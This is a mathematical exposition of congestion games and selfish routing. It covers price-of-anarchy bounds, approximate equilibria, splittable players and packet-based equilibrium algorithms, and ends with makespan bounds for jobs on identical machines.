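The ratio of 4/3 in Game 1 is the worst possible when players share affine costs, c_r(x) = a_r·x + b_r, with a_r and b_r at least zero. Roughgarden and Tardos first proved this. A shorter proof, following a geometric argument that Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses published in 2008, starts from the variational inequality. Let x be the equilibrium loads, y the best loads, and C the total cost. The right-hand side of the inequality uses the equilibrium costs, and replacing them with the costs at loads y gives

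C(x) ≤ Σ_r c_r(x_r) · y_r = C(y) + Σ_r a_r · (x_r − y_r) · y_r.

The product (x_r − y_r) · y_r is largest when y_r is half of x_r, so it is at most x_r²/4. Since a_r·x_r² is at most the total cost of resource r in equilibrium, the last sum is at most C(x)/4. Therefore C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4, so C(x) ≤ (4/3)·C(y). In Game 1, the best load on A is exactly half the equilibrium load, and every step is an equality.

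For all nondecreasing costs, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the equilibrium never costs more than the best way to serve twice as much load. Let y now be loads that serve twice every population's demand. If each resource's cost stayed at its equilibrium value c_r(x_r), the total cost of y would be at least 2C(x). Replacing these values with the costs at loads y lowers the total by at most C(x), because a resource's cost can fall only if y_r is below x_r, and the saving on that resource is then at most x_r·c_r(x_r). So C(y) is at least C(x). In Game 1, the best way to serve 8 units costs 28, while the equilibrium costs 16.

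### Why two resources are enough

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, showed how to find the price of anarchy for many other classes of cost functions by looking only at games like Game 1. Take a cost function c and a load x. Let one resource have cost function c, let the other always cost c(x), and let the total load be x. It is an equilibrium for everyone to use the first resource, with a total cost of x·c(x). If a planner puts only y units there, the ratio of the equilibrium cost to the planner's cost is

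x·c(x) / [y·c(y) + (x − y)·c(x)].

Let α be the supremum of this ratio, the smallest number that it never exceeds, over all cost functions in the class and all loads x and y with y ≤ x. Then no game with costs from this class has a ratio above α. By the definition of α, every resource satisfies

x_r·c_r(x_r)/α ≤ y_r·c_r(y_r) + (x_r − y_r)·c_r(x_r).

This also holds if y_r is greater than x_r, because the right-hand side is then at least x_r·c_r(x_r). Summing over all resources gives C(x)/α on the left. On the right, the first terms sum to C(y), and the rest sum to at most zero by the variational inequality. So C(x) ≤ α·C(y).

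The proof never uses the restriction that each player chooses a single resource. In a road network, the variational inequality holds because every driver takes a lowest-cost route at the equilibrium costs, and the rest of the proof treats each road separately. The ratio is therefore at most α for every network, and two parallel resources come as close to α as we like if the class includes constant costs. Roughgarden's proof is longer and assumes that x·c(x) is convex. The paper left open whether this assumption was necessary, but the shorter proof does not use it.

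If the class of cost functions contains no constants, two resources may not be enough to reach the worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost. Roughgarden showed that many parallel resources can approximate a constant cost if, for every positive number, the class contains a function with that value at zero load. The load is spread so thinly that each resource's cost hardly rises. If every cost function is 1 + x, however, every equilibrium on parallel resources is optimal, although the ratio can still approach 4/3 in networks with longer paths.

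Simple networks are the worst case only in this setting. Roughgarden points out that complex networks can lose more efficiency at equilibrium than parallel links if each player carries a significant share of the traffic, or if the social cost is the longest delay instead of the total.

### Steeper costs

For polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients, the worst case is one unit of load and two resources with costs x^d and 1. In equilibrium, all the load uses the first resource, at a total cost of 1. The best split puts only (d + 1)^(−1/d) units there, which gives a price of anarchy of

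1 / [1 − d · (d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d)].

| Degree d | Best load on the steep resource | Total cost of the best split | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.615 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.528 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 0.465 | 2.151 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.285 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.055 | 18.3 |

At degree 100, moving 4.5% of the players to the other resource cuts each remaining player's cost from 1 to about 0.01. For large d, the best split moves a share of roughly (ln d)/d, and the players who move account for most of the total cost that remains. The price of anarchy therefore grows without limit, in proportion to d/ln d.

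Roughgarden also considered a standard model of a queue, in which a server of capacity u has an expected delay of 1/(u − x). If total traffic is at most R and every server has a capacity of at least u_min, which is greater than R, the price of anarchy for networks is

½ · [1 + √(u_min/(u_min − R))].

This is 1.5 if traffic can reach 75% of the smallest capacity, and 5.5 if it can reach 99%. These values are upper bounds for singleton games.

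### How typical the worst case is

In the worst-case examples, the steep resource costs nothing when empty and the other resource always has a positive cost. In *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020), Benita, Bilò and colleagues object that this is like choosing between a direct route to work and one that circles the globe. They therefore limit each player to options that cost, when empty, at most 1 + θ times as much as the player's cheapest option. In travel data from Singapore, they found that θ was below 1 for almost 80% of commuters, meaning that their routes were less than twice as long as the shortest.

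| Costs | Parallel resources, θ = 1 | General games, θ = 1 | No limit on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| affine | 1.143 | 1.207 | 1.333 |
| polynomials of degree up to 4 | 1.365 | 1.699 | 2.151 |

Adding 4 to both costs in Game 1 reproduces the first figure. Resource A then costs 4 when empty, and B always costs 8. The equilibrium and the best split do not change, but their total costs each rise by 16, to 32 and 28, so the ratio falls to 8/7. With this limit, parallel resources no longer reproduce the worst case of every network. The bounds for general games also cover singleton games in which players have different menus.

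If every resource r has cost a_r·x, the equilibrium is optimal because the total cost is 2Φ, so the same assignment minimizes both. This also holds when every cost has the form a_r·x^d with the same d, where the total cost is (d + 1)Φ. When costs can include powers of x from 1 to 4 but no constants, Benita and colleagues put the price of anarchy at only 1.168.

The efficiency loss also depends on the total load. Game 1 has no loss when the load is 2 or less, because it is best for everyone to use A. When the load D is at least 4, the total cost is 4D at equilibrium and 4D − 4 under the best split. The ratio falls from 4/3 at a load of 4 to 40/39 at a load of 40. Benita and colleagues cite work showing that, for many natural cost functions, the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic.

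### When players accept slightly higher costs

Drivers may not notice or care that another route is slightly faster. In an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, each player's cost is at most 1 + ε times the lowest cost available to that player. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang compare the total cost of such equilibria with that of an exact equilibrium.

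For parallel resources with a common menu, the total cost of an approximate equilibrium is within a factor of 1 + ε of the total cost of the exact equilibrium. Suppose everyone has a cost of L in the exact equilibrium. Since the total load is the same in both, some resource used in the approximate equilibrium has at least as much load as in the exact one, so it costs at least L. The lowest resource cost is then at least L/(1 + ε), and so is every player's cost. Similarly, some resource used in the exact equilibrium has no more load in the approximate one, so it costs at most L, and no player's cost exceeds (1 + ε)L.

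If players in Game 1 tolerate costs 10% above the minimum, about 0.36 units can stay on B, and the total cost falls from 16 to about 14.7. The players on B would have to accept twice the cost of A to sustain the best split.

A small tolerance can have a much larger effect on total cost when players use several resources. In an example with ten copies of Pigou's network in a row, each driver's route is about 1% slower than the fastest, but everyone's travel time is 9% lower than in the exact equilibrium. For polynomial costs of degree d and a small tolerance ε, Cheng and Jiang show that the largest relative change in either direction is about √(dε). With affine costs and a tolerance of 1%, the total cost could fall by about 9% or rise by about 11%. These bounds also apply to singleton games with different menus, where the simple argument for parallel resources fails.

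### From many small players to a continuum

Real populations are finite, so the continuum is useful only if it approximates games with many players. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that it does under three conditions, for a fixed set of resources with continuous, nondecreasing costs:

- the number of players grows without limit;
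- the weight of the largest player shrinks to zero;
- the total weight of the players with each menu approaches a fixed amount.

The loads in any sequence of equilibria then approach the set of Wardrop equilibria. If costs are strictly increasing, they approach the unique Wardrop loads. The result also covers mixed equilibria, so it holds even for weighted games that have no pure equilibrium. Milchtaich had proved a similar result in 2000 for pure equilibria of singleton games in which players have equal weights and costs that depend on their type.

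The proof must account for two differences between finite players and a continuum. First, a finite player adds its own weight to any resource it joins, but this weight shrinks to zero in the limit. Second, players who randomise make the loads uncertain. The variance of a resource's load is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared weights, and so at most a quarter of the largest weight times the total weight. For equal players with a total weight of 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.05 with 100 players and 0.005 with 10,000.

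To see the limit in Game 1, let n players each have weight w = 4/n. In every pure equilibrium, at most one player is on B, since a second would gain by moving to A. If one player is on B, the total cost is 16 − 4w + w², which is 13 for four players, about 15.84 for a hundred, and approaches 16 as n grows. The worst equilibrium costs 16 for every n, so adding players raises only the cost of the better equilibrium. The nonatomic bound also holds for some finite games, including unweighted games on parallel links with a common menu.

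A large number of players does not guarantee that each one has a negligible effect on congestion. A million players spread over half a million servers average only two per server, so each arrival still has a large effect. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) stresses that each player's effect must vanish. It also notes that convergence may take a very large number of players, so the continuum can be a poor substitute for a finite game.

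Cominetti and colleagues also study players who have unit weight but take part with a small probability, like the drivers who might be on a road in a given minute. As the number of potential players grows and these probabilities shrink, the loads stay random and approach Poisson distributions. Their averages are the loads of a Wardrop equilibrium with different cost functions, since a player who takes part adds a full unit to a random load. If four players take part in Game 1 on average, a player who joins A when its average load is x expects a cost of 1 + x. The average loads are then 3 on A and 1 on B, instead of 4 and 0. To show that this version can be realistic, Cominetti and colleagues use two years of traffic counts from a point in Dublin, where the number of cars passing in ten minutes on Thursday mornings roughly followed a Poisson distribution.

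## Splittable loads: players who divide their demand

Players with splittable loads take into account the congestion they cause for their own load, unlike players in a continuum. Pure equilibria exist under mild conditions, even when players differ in size and costs. If each unit of demand uses a single resource, the equilibrium is usually unique.

Player i divides its demand d_i among the resources on its menu, placing an amount x_i,r on resource r, to minimise its total cost Σ_r x_i,r · c_r(x_r). Cost functions in this section are differentiable, nondecreasing and convex, so each extra unit of load raises the cost by at least as much as the one before.

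### The marginal-cost condition

Suppose player i adds a small amount δ to resource r. The new load costs about δ · c_r(x_r). It also raises the cost per unit by δ · c_r′(x_r), which the player pays on the x_i,r units it already has there. Its *marginal cost* on r is therefore

m_i,r = c_r(x_r) + x_i,r · c_r′(x_r).

If player i uses r and m_i,r is higher than m_i,s, it can lower its total cost by moving a little load from r to s. In equilibrium, a player's marginal cost is therefore the same on every resource it uses, and at least as high on the rest of its menu. This condition is also sufficient, because a player's total cost is a convex function of the amounts it places on its resources. If no small change to the player's division lowers that cost, the division is a best response.

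A nonatomic player compares resources by c_r(x_r), while a planner minimising the total cost compares them by c_r(x_r) + x_r · c_r′(x_r). A splittable player is in between and behaves like the planner if it owns the entire load.

Suppose n equal players share the load of 4 in Game 1, where A costs as much as its load and B always costs 4. If the load on A is x, each player has x/n there, so its marginal cost is x + x/n on A and 4 on B. Setting these equal gives

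x = 4n/(n + 1).

The total cost is (x − 2)² + 12, as before.

| Players | Load on A | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 12.44 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 13.44 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 14.68 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 15.84 |
| continuum | 4 | 16 |

If one player has 3 units and the other has 1, the small player puts everything on A and the large one puts 1.5 units on each resource. The load on A is 2.5, so the small player's marginal cost there is 3.5, less than the 4 it would have on B. The large player's marginal cost is 4 on both. The small player's cost is 2.5 per unit and the large player's averages 3.25, because only the large player has enough demand to gain from sending some of it to B.

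### Existence and uniqueness

Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, show that an equilibrium exists by using a theorem Rosen proved in 1965 for games with convex costs. The possible divisions of all the demands form a closed, bounded and convex set. Because costs are convex, any weighted average of a player's best responses is also a best response. Because costs are continuous, the best responses have no gaps as the other players' loads vary. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a combination of divisions in which every player is using a best response. This argument also works for routes through a network.

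Whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the structure of the strategies. Orda and colleagues proved uniqueness for parallel links, and the proof below is a shorter version of theirs. It assumes strictly increasing costs, so a player's marginal cost on a resource rises if the player puts more load there and the resource's total load does not fall.

Suppose there are two equilibria with different loads, and let R be the set of resources whose load is higher in the second. Together, the players put more on R in the second equilibrium than in the first, so at least one player does. Since this player's demand is fixed, it puts less on the other resources. We can therefore find a resource r in R where its amount has risen and a resource s outside R where its amount has fallen. Write m for its marginal costs in the first equilibrium and m′ for those in the second. Then

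m′_r ≤ m′_s < m_s ≤ m_r < m′_r.

The first step holds because the player uses r in the second equilibrium, and the third because the player uses s in the first. The second step holds because the player's own amount on s has fallen and the load there has not risen, and the fourth because both have risen on r. The chain implies m′_r < m′_r, which is impossible, so the loads must be the same in both equilibria.

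If the loads are the same but some player divides its demand differently, that player puts more on some resource r and less on some resource s. The same chain leads to the same contradiction.

The proof compares each player's marginal costs only with that player's other marginal costs, so it also covers player-specific costs and different menus. Unsplittable players who differ in both weights and costs may have no pure equilibrium, but if they can divide their loads, they have exactly one. Game 1 also has a unique equilibrium, although B's cost is constant, because the proof needs only one strict inequality in its chain. Two resources with the same constant cost would allow many equilibria, as they do with a continuum of players.

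### How players of different sizes use the resources

When players have the same costs and menus, a larger player puts at least as much demand on every resource as a smaller one. Orda and colleagues prove this by comparing marginal costs. Suppose the larger player has more demand on resource r than the smaller one, and the smaller player uses another resource s. The smaller player's marginal cost on s is at most its marginal cost on r, which is less than the larger player's marginal cost on r, which in turn is at most the larger player's marginal cost on s. Both players face the same total load on s, so the larger player must have more demand there too. Players of equal size therefore divide their demand identically, and smaller players avoid any resource that a larger player avoids.

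Players may rank the resources differently. If Game 1 has players with 5 units and 1 unit, the small player puts everything on A, while the large one puts 1.5 units on A and 3.5 on B. Orda and colleagues explain that small users look for links with low delay, and large users for links whose delay rises slowly. For the queueing delay 1/(u − x) on a link of capacity u, a link with lower delay also has delay that rises more slowly, so every user sends at least as much over a link of higher capacity as over one of lower capacity.

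Orda and colleagues also show that two players with two links converge to the equilibrium if they take turns making best responses. Suppose the two players in Game 1 have 2 units each. If one player has z units on A, the other's best response is to put 2 − z/2 units there. If player 2 starts with 2 units on A, player 1 responds with 1, player 2 with 1.5, player 1 with 1.25 and player 2 with 1.375. Each step halves the distance to the equilibrium amount of 4/3. Orda and colleagues caution that the proof does not readily extend to more players or links.

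### Why networks can lose uniqueness

In a network, a player who changes routes alters its load on several links at once. Other players may have shifted their loads in the opposite direction on some of these links, so the player's marginal costs need not all change in the direction that the proof requires. Orda and colleagues construct a four-node network in which two users, each with a demand of 40, have two equilibria. On one of the links leaving the origin, the users send 22 and 18 units in one equilibrium and 20 and 23 in the other.

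The users in that example have different costs. Bhaskar and colleagues later found a network with several equilibria even though all players had the same costs. Their example used very steep cost functions, and steepness turns out to be what matters. Altman, Başar and colleagues, in *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs*, proved uniqueness in general networks for a class of polynomial costs. These have the form a·x^d + b, where d is 1, 2 or 3. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, found the exact limit for n players:

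x · c″(x) ≤ [2 + 4/(n − 1)] · c′(x).

If every cost function c satisfies this inequality and c(x) + x · c′(x) is strictly increasing, the equilibrium is unique whatever convex set of divisions each player can choose from. Conversely, if a class of cost functions is closed under multiplying by positive numbers and adding constants, and some function in it violates either condition, then some n-player network game with costs from the class has more than one equilibrium.

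For the cost x^d, the left-hand side is (d − 1) times c′(x), so the limit on d is 3 + 4/(n − 1).

| Players | Highest whole-number degree that guarantees uniqueness in every network |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 or 5 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 3 |

The first row matches a calculation by Orda and colleagues, whose sufficient condition for two users held only up to degree 7. With fourth-power road delays, the equilibrium is always unique for up to five firms, but some networks have several equilibria with six. On parallel resources, strictly increasing convex costs guarantee a unique equilibrium however steep they are.

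### Adjusting towards equilibrium

Harks shows that the same inequality determines whether a simple adjustment process is stable. The process is based on the Frank-Wolfe method for minimising a function. Each player calculates its current marginal costs, finds the division of its load that would minimise its cost if those marginal costs stayed fixed, and gradually shifts its load towards that division. This requires less calculation than a best response, for which the player must predict how its own shift will change the marginal costs.

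In the version that Harks studies most closely, the player adds a penalty when it chooses the target, equal to η/2 times the sum of the squared amounts it places on the resources. The penalty makes the target vary smoothly, but the process settles slightly away from the true equilibrium. In Game 1 with two equal players and η = 0.1, each player ends with 1.3125 units on A instead of 1.3333.

If costs satisfy the inequality, this process converges from any starting point. If a class of the kind described above contains a function that violates the inequality, then in some game the process moves away from a resting point after a small disturbance. With three players, this can happen with polynomials of degree 6, just above the limit in the table.

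Parallel links are again more stable. When all players can use the same links and each player uses every link at a resting point, the process returns to that point exponentially fast after a small disturbance, even if costs violate the inequality. This guarantee does not cover starting points far from the resting point.

### When market power does no harm

In Game 1, splittable players always have a lower total cost than the continuum, and the cost rises as the load is divided among more players. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, prove that this holds in every network for players of equal size who travel between the same two points. Their proof uses a potential function, which takes a simple form for parallel resources. Each of n equal players has x_r/n units on resource r in equilibrium, so its marginal cost is c_r(x_r) +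 (x_r/n) · c_r′(x_r). This is the slope of

(1/n) · C + (1 − 1/n) · Φ,

where C is the total cost and Φ is the potential for a continuum. The equilibrium loads minimise this mixture. A single player minimises C, and as n grows, more of the weight shifts to Φ, so C cannot fall.

On parallel resources, the players need not be equal. Cominetti and colleagues report that Hayrapetyan and co-authors reached a similar conclusion for parallel links in 2006. The following argument shows why a continuum never does better when all players can use the same resources.

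Let x be the loads in the splittable equilibrium and w the loads in the Wardrop equilibrium, where every used resource has the same cost L. To get from x to w, we have to move load from some resources to others. Let r be a resource that loses load and s one that gains it. At loads x, r costs at least L and s costs at most L. Each of the k players on r has a marginal cost there no higher than its marginal cost on s. Adding up these k inequalities gives

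k · c_r + x_r · c_r′ ≤ k · c_s + x_s · c_s′,

with all costs and slopes taken at loads x. Since c_r is at least c_s, the inequality still holds if we replace k by 1. It then says that moving a little load from r to s does not lower the total cost. The total cost is convex, so moving the full amount does not lower it either, and w costs at least as much as x.

The conclusion can fail if menus differ. Suppose player 1 has a demand of 1 and can use A or B, while player 2 has a demand of 4 and can use only B. At load x, the cost per unit is x on A and x/4 on B. In the Wardrop equilibrium, all of player 1's load is on A, every unit costs 1, and the total cost is 5, the minimum. As a splittable player, player 1 moves 0.4 units to B, which makes its marginal cost 1.2 on both resources. This lowers its own cost from 1 to 0.8 but raises player 2's from 4 to 4.4, for a total of 5.2.

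Cominetti and colleagues also describe networks in which firms that combine their demands end up worse off. This can happen even in Game 1. With four equal players, each has a cost of 3.36. If two of them merge, the merged player puts 1 unit on A and 1 on B, while the other two put everything on A. The load on A falls from 3.2 to 3, and the total cost falls from 13.44 to 13. Each outsider's cost falls to 3, but the merged player's cost is 7, up from the 6.72 that its two members had together.

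### The worst case for splittable players

Several earlier papers had proposed bounds on the price of anarchy for splittable players, but Cominetti and colleagues found problems in these results and gave the first valid upper bounds. With affine costs, c_r(x) = a_r·x + b_r, the price of anarchy is at most 3/2. To prove this, let x be an equilibrium and y the best assignment. At its equilibrium marginal costs, no player could pay less by dividing its demand as in y. Adding these inequalities over all players and rearranging gives

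C(x) ≤ Σ_r [c_r(x_r) · y_r + a_r · Σ_i x_i,r · (y_i,r − x_i,r)].

Each product x_i,r · (y_i,r − x_i,r) is at most y_i,r²/4, so the inner sum is at most y_r²/4. The product x_r · y_r is at most x_r²/3 + 3y_r²/4. Substituting both bounds gives C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/3, so C(x) ≤ (3/2) · C(y).

The same approach gives a bound of [(1 + √(d + 1))/2]^(d+1) when every cost is a multiple of x^d. This is about 2.55 for d = 2 and 5.06 for d = 3. In *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015) characterise the worst case for these games in terms of the cost functions allowed. Their bounds also cover correlated equilibria, in which players follow recommendations from a shared random signal.

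If all players have the same menu, the comparison with a continuum limits the price of anarchy to 4/3 for affine costs, and Game 1 approaches this value as the number of players grows. The following construction shows that singleton games in which players have different menus can come arbitrarily close to the bound of 3/2.

The levels are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each has N resources and N players, where N is large. A resource on level k costs (8/3)^k · x. Each player on level k has a demand of 2^(−k) and can use its own resource on that level or any resource on the next. Another N players have a demand of 1 each and can use any resource on level 0 or a private resource that always costs 3/2.

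- If every player uses its own or private resource, the total cost divided by N is 3/2 + 1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + … = 4.5.
- In equilibrium, the extra players spread their loads evenly over level 0. Every other player keeps half its demand on its own resource and spreads the rest evenly over the next level. Each resource on level k then has a load of 1.5 · 2^(−k), and the total cost divided by N is 2.25 · [1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + …] = 6.75.

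For large N, a player on level k has the same marginal cost, 2 · (4/3)^k, on its own resource and on the resources of the next level, where its share of each resource is negligible. The ratio of the two totals is 3/2. A finite game can get arbitrarily close to this ratio if it has enough levels and the players on the last level have an alternative with a suitable constant cost.

Making market shares more equal does not always lower the total cost. In Game 1, two players with 2 units each have a total cost of 12.44, while players with 3 units and 1 unit have a total cost of 12.25. This is consistent with the bound that Cominetti and colleagues give for players who share an origin and a destination. Their bound improves as market shares become more similar, but it limits the worst case and does not predict the cost in a particular game.

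### Dividing demand into packets

Many loads come in units that players cannot divide, such as lorries or computing jobs. In an *integer-splittable* game, each player divides its demand into packets of a common size k and puts each packet on one resource. This generalises the unweighted game, in which every player has a single packet. Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, credits Tran-Thanh and colleagues with proving that pure equilibria exist when all players have the same nonnegative, nondecreasing and convex cost functions.

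The equilibrium condition compares the saving from removing a packet with the cost of adding it elsewhere. With player-specific affine costs a_i,r · x + b_i,r, the saving per unit from removing a packet from r is

a_i,r · (x_r + x_i,r − k) + b_i,r,

and the cost per unit of adding one is the same expression with + k instead of − k. In equilibrium, no player's saving on any resource it uses exceeds its cost of adding the packet to another. As k shrinks, both expressions approach the player's marginal cost.

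A game with a unique equilibrium when demand is fully divisible can have several when players must divide their demand into packets. Suppose two players in Game 1 have 2 units each. With packets of size 1, it is an equilibrium for each player to put one packet on A, or for one player to put two packets there and the other to put one. The load on A is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. With packets of size 1/2, the load is 2.5 or 3, and with fully divisible demand it is 8/3. *Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior* (Altman and Touati, 2015) shows the same effect in a network where two computing centres can forward jobs to each other. In one example, each centre has four indivisible connections. There is an equilibrium where each centre forwards one connection and another where each forwards two, but only one equilibrium remains in the limit of fully divisible traffic.

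### Computing the exact equilibrium by halving packets

When each resource has the same affine cost function for all players, the game has a convex potential, which standard methods can minimise to any desired accuracy. It is the potential for weighted players, with the amounts x_i,r in place of the weights. This potential is not available when costs are player-specific. Harks and Timmermans found the first polynomial-time algorithm for singleton games with player-specific affine costs and positive slopes, and it computes the equilibrium exactly.

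The hard part is finding which resources each player uses. Once these are known, the equilibrium can be found by solving linear equations, which state that each player's amounts add up to its demand and that its marginal costs are equal on the resources it uses. Harks and Timmermans find these resources by solving a game in which players assign their demand in very small packets.

1. If there are m resources, every load in an equilibrium with packets of size k is within mk of the load in the exact equilibrium. Each player's amount on each resource is within m²k of its exact amount.
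2. The exact amounts solve linear equations with rational coefficients, so they are fractions with a common denominator. Harks and Timmermans bound this denominator, which gives a number k* such that every positive amount is at least k*.
3. They choose a packet size k₀ for which m²k₀ is at most half of k*. If a player has less than m²k₀ on a resource in the packet game, it does not use that resource in the exact equilibrium. If it has m²k₀ or more, it does.

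The formula for k₀ gives tiny packets. For ten players and ten resources, with all inputs whole numbers up to 4, k₀ is about 2^(−640), so a single unit of demand contains more than 10^190 packets. An earlier algorithm cannot handle such a game because it adds packets one at a time and its running time grows with the cube of the number of packets.

Harks and Timmermans instead start with packets larger than any player's demand, so no player can place one yet. They then repeat two steps:

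- They halve the packet size and restore equilibrium. The player who gains most from moving a packet goes first. Its move may leave a gap on the old resource and a surplus on the new one, so a chain of further moves fills the gap and another spreads the surplus.
- Each player who still has enough unplaced demand for a packet adds one to its best resource. Other players may then move packets in turn, as in the insertion method for player-specific costs.

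In the example, about 640 halvings are enough. Each halving takes a polynomial number of moves, because equilibria for packets of size 2k and k are close. The proven bound on the running time is of order n²m¹⁴ · log(d/k₀), where d is the largest demand. This bound is polynomial, but the factor m¹⁴ is already 10¹⁴ for ten resources.

The exact method relies on affine costs. If A costs x² and B costs 4, a single player with 4 units puts 2/√3 units on A. This number is irrational, so linear equations with rational coefficients cannot produce it. *Computing Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games with Convex Costs* (2018) considers increasing, convex costs where neither the costs nor their slopes change too quickly. It shows that for any ε > 0, there is a packet size small enough that every packet equilibrium is an ε-approximate equilibrium of the original game.

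### Beyond single resources

In November 2026, Harks extended the results on uniqueness and exact computation to players who face limits on groups of resources. A firm with a demand of 3, for example, might be allowed to put at most 2 units on any one resource and at most 2 on A and B combined. The limits must form a *polymatroid*, which means that adding a resource to a group never lowers the group's limit and never raises it by more than adding the same resource to a smaller group within it would. Polymatroids are the divisible counterpart of matroids. A singleton game is the special case in which every group's limit equals the player's demand.

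Harks proves that the equilibrium is unique for any such limits, provided that the costs, which may be player-specific, are strictly increasing and convex and have continuous slopes. This settles a question that Harks and Timmermans had left open. The proof resembles the one for parallel resources, which compares a resource r where a player's amount has risen with a resource s where it has fallen. With group limits, however, the player may be unable to move load directly between two such resources.

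An example with networks on four points shows the problem. Each strategy is a set of three links that connects all the points, and a player moving from one set towards the other within the required pattern has to exchange two links at once. Harks uses an exchange theorem for matroids to show that some combined shift is always possible in one equilibrium and its reverse is possible in the other. Either the shift or its reverse would lower the player's cost, so the two cannot both be equilibria.

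Harks also computes the exact equilibrium in polynomial time by halving packets, provided the limits are whole numbers and the player-specific costs are affine with rational coefficients and positive slopes. A limit of 1 rules out any packet larger than 1, so the algorithm rounds the limits up at first and tightens them as the packets shrink. At each stage it keeps most of the previous allocation fixed, but leaves each player enough movable load that it overlooks no profitable move.

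These results do not extend to arbitrary routes through a network. Harks notes that Klimm and Warode proved the problem PPAD-complete for networks with player-specific affine costs. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no fast general method is known. It includes finding a mixed equilibrium of any finite two-player game.

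## Efficiency measured by makespan

When jobs cannot be split, one machine may run long after the others have finished, whereas splittable players can even out the load across their resources. The makespan, which is the time when the last machine finishes, reflects this imbalance. It is the social cost in the game for which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou first defined the price of anarchy. In that game, each of n weighted jobs chooses one of m machines, and a job's cost is the completion time of its machine. Below, OPT is the smallest possible makespan and W is the total weight of all jobs.

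Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou also consider machines that run their jobs one after another in random order, instead of finishing them all together. A job then waits, on average, for half of the other work on its machine, which halves the part of its expected completion time that depends on its choice of machine. On identical machines that start empty, jobs therefore have the same preferences in both versions, and the equilibria are the same.

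### Identical machines

Game 2 has three identical machines, two jobs of size 3 and six of size 1, and its smallest possible makespan is 4. Suppose both large jobs are on the first machine and the other two machines have three small jobs each, so the loads are 6, 3 and 3. A large job that moved would still have a cost of 3 + 3 = 6, and a small job's cost would rise from 3 to at least 4. The assignment is therefore a pure equilibrium with a makespan of 6, which is 3/2 times OPT.

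No pure equilibrium on three identical machines has a higher ratio. To prove this for any number of machines m, let L be the makespan of an equilibrium and take a machine with load L. If it has only one job, every assignment has a makespan of at least L, so the equilibrium is optimal. Otherwise, its lightest job weighs at most L/2. This job does not gain by moving, so every other machine has a load of at least L/2. The total load is then at least

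L + (m − 1) · L/2 = (m + 1) · L/2.

OPT is at least the average load per machine, so OPT ≥ (m + 1)L/(2m), and therefore

L ≤ [2 − 2/(m + 1)] · OPT.

The bound is 4/3 for two machines, 3/2 for three and about 1.82 for ten. For every number of machines m, it is attained with two jobs of size m and m(m − 1) jobs of size 1. In one equilibrium, the two large jobs share a machine and every other machine has load m, so the makespan is 2m. The best assignment gives every machine a load of m + 1.

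The loss of efficiency comes from large jobs. If the fullest machine in a pure equilibrium has load L and its lightest job has weight w, each of the other m − 1 machines has a load of at least L − w, so L ≤ OPT + (1 − 1/m)·w, where OPT is the lowest possible makespan. When no job weighs more than a tenth of OPT, the makespan of any pure equilibrium is therefore within 10% of OPT.

### When jobs choose at random

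Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou let jobs randomise and measure the expected makespan, which can be higher than the makespan of a pure equilibrium. Suppose two jobs of weight 1 each choose between two identical machines with equal probability. Each job's expected cost is 1.5 on either machine, so this is a mixed equilibrium. The jobs share a machine half the time, so the expected makespan is 1.5, whereas OPT is 1.

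They proved that 3/2 is the worst ratio for two identical machines, however many jobs there are. Let q_i be the probability that job i is on the fullest machine, with a fixed rule for ties. The expected makespan is then Σ q_i w_i. Two jobs i and k can both be on the fullest machine only if they choose the same machine. If they do so with probability t_ik, then

q_i + q_k ≤ 1 + t_ik.

In equilibrium, job i does no worse than if it tossed a fair coin, so it expects to share its machine with at most half the weight of the other jobs. This means that the sum of t_ik·w_k over the other jobs is at most half their total weight. Multiplying the inequality above by w_k, adding over all jobs k other than i, and rearranging gives

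expected makespan ≤ (3/2 − q_i) · W + (2q_i − 3/2) · w_i.

If some job has q_i ≥ 3/4, substituting the bounds W ≤ 2·OPT and w_i ≤ OPT turns the right-hand side into (3/2)·OPT. If every q_i is below 3/4, the expected makespan is at most (3/4)·W, which is also at most (3/2)·OPT.

The ratio grows without limit as the number of machines increases. Let m jobs of weight 1 each choose one of m machines with equal probability. This is an equilibrium because, for each job, the other jobs put the same expected load on every machine. OPT is 1, and the expected makespan is the expected number of balls in the fullest bin when m balls fall at random into m bins. For three machines it is 17/9 (about 1.89), above the worst pure ratio of 1.5.

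A given machine receives a particular set of j jobs with probability 1/m^j, and there are at most m^j/j! such sets. The machine therefore has at least j jobs with probability at most 1/j!, and the expected number of machines with at least j jobs is at most m/j!. The fullest machine is unlikely to have many more jobs than the j at which j! reaches m. Both this j and the expected makespan grow in proportion to log m/log log m. With a million machines, the expected makespan is about 9, whereas the makespan of a pure equilibrium on identical machines is always less than twice OPT.

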